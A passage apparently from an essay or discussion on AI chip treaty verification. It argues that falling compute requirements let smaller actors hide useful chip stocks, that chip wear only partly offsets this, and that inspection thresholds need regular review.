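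Falling requirements strengthen the critics' case about access, because monitors would have to enter more and smaller buildings every year, and a government that signed today would have to expect that. Falling requirements also weaken the argument that fear would prevent cheating. Only a major power could hide 100,000 chips, but many companies and smaller states, some of which may not be afraid, could hide 1,000.

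Wear, however, would reduce what a hidden stock of chips could do. The commenter who doubts that states would cheat believes that most AI chips fail after about five years. If half of the stock failed every five years and the owner couldn't replace them, a quarter would be left after ten. But even if compute requirements halved only every two years, each surviving chip could then do the work of 32 original chips, so the stock could do eight times as much as it could at the start.

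An agreement with a fixed coverage target would therefore offer less protection every year. The parties could require regular reviews that lower the minimum size of site the monitor must be able to find, and decide beforehand what happens if the monitor can't find sites that small.
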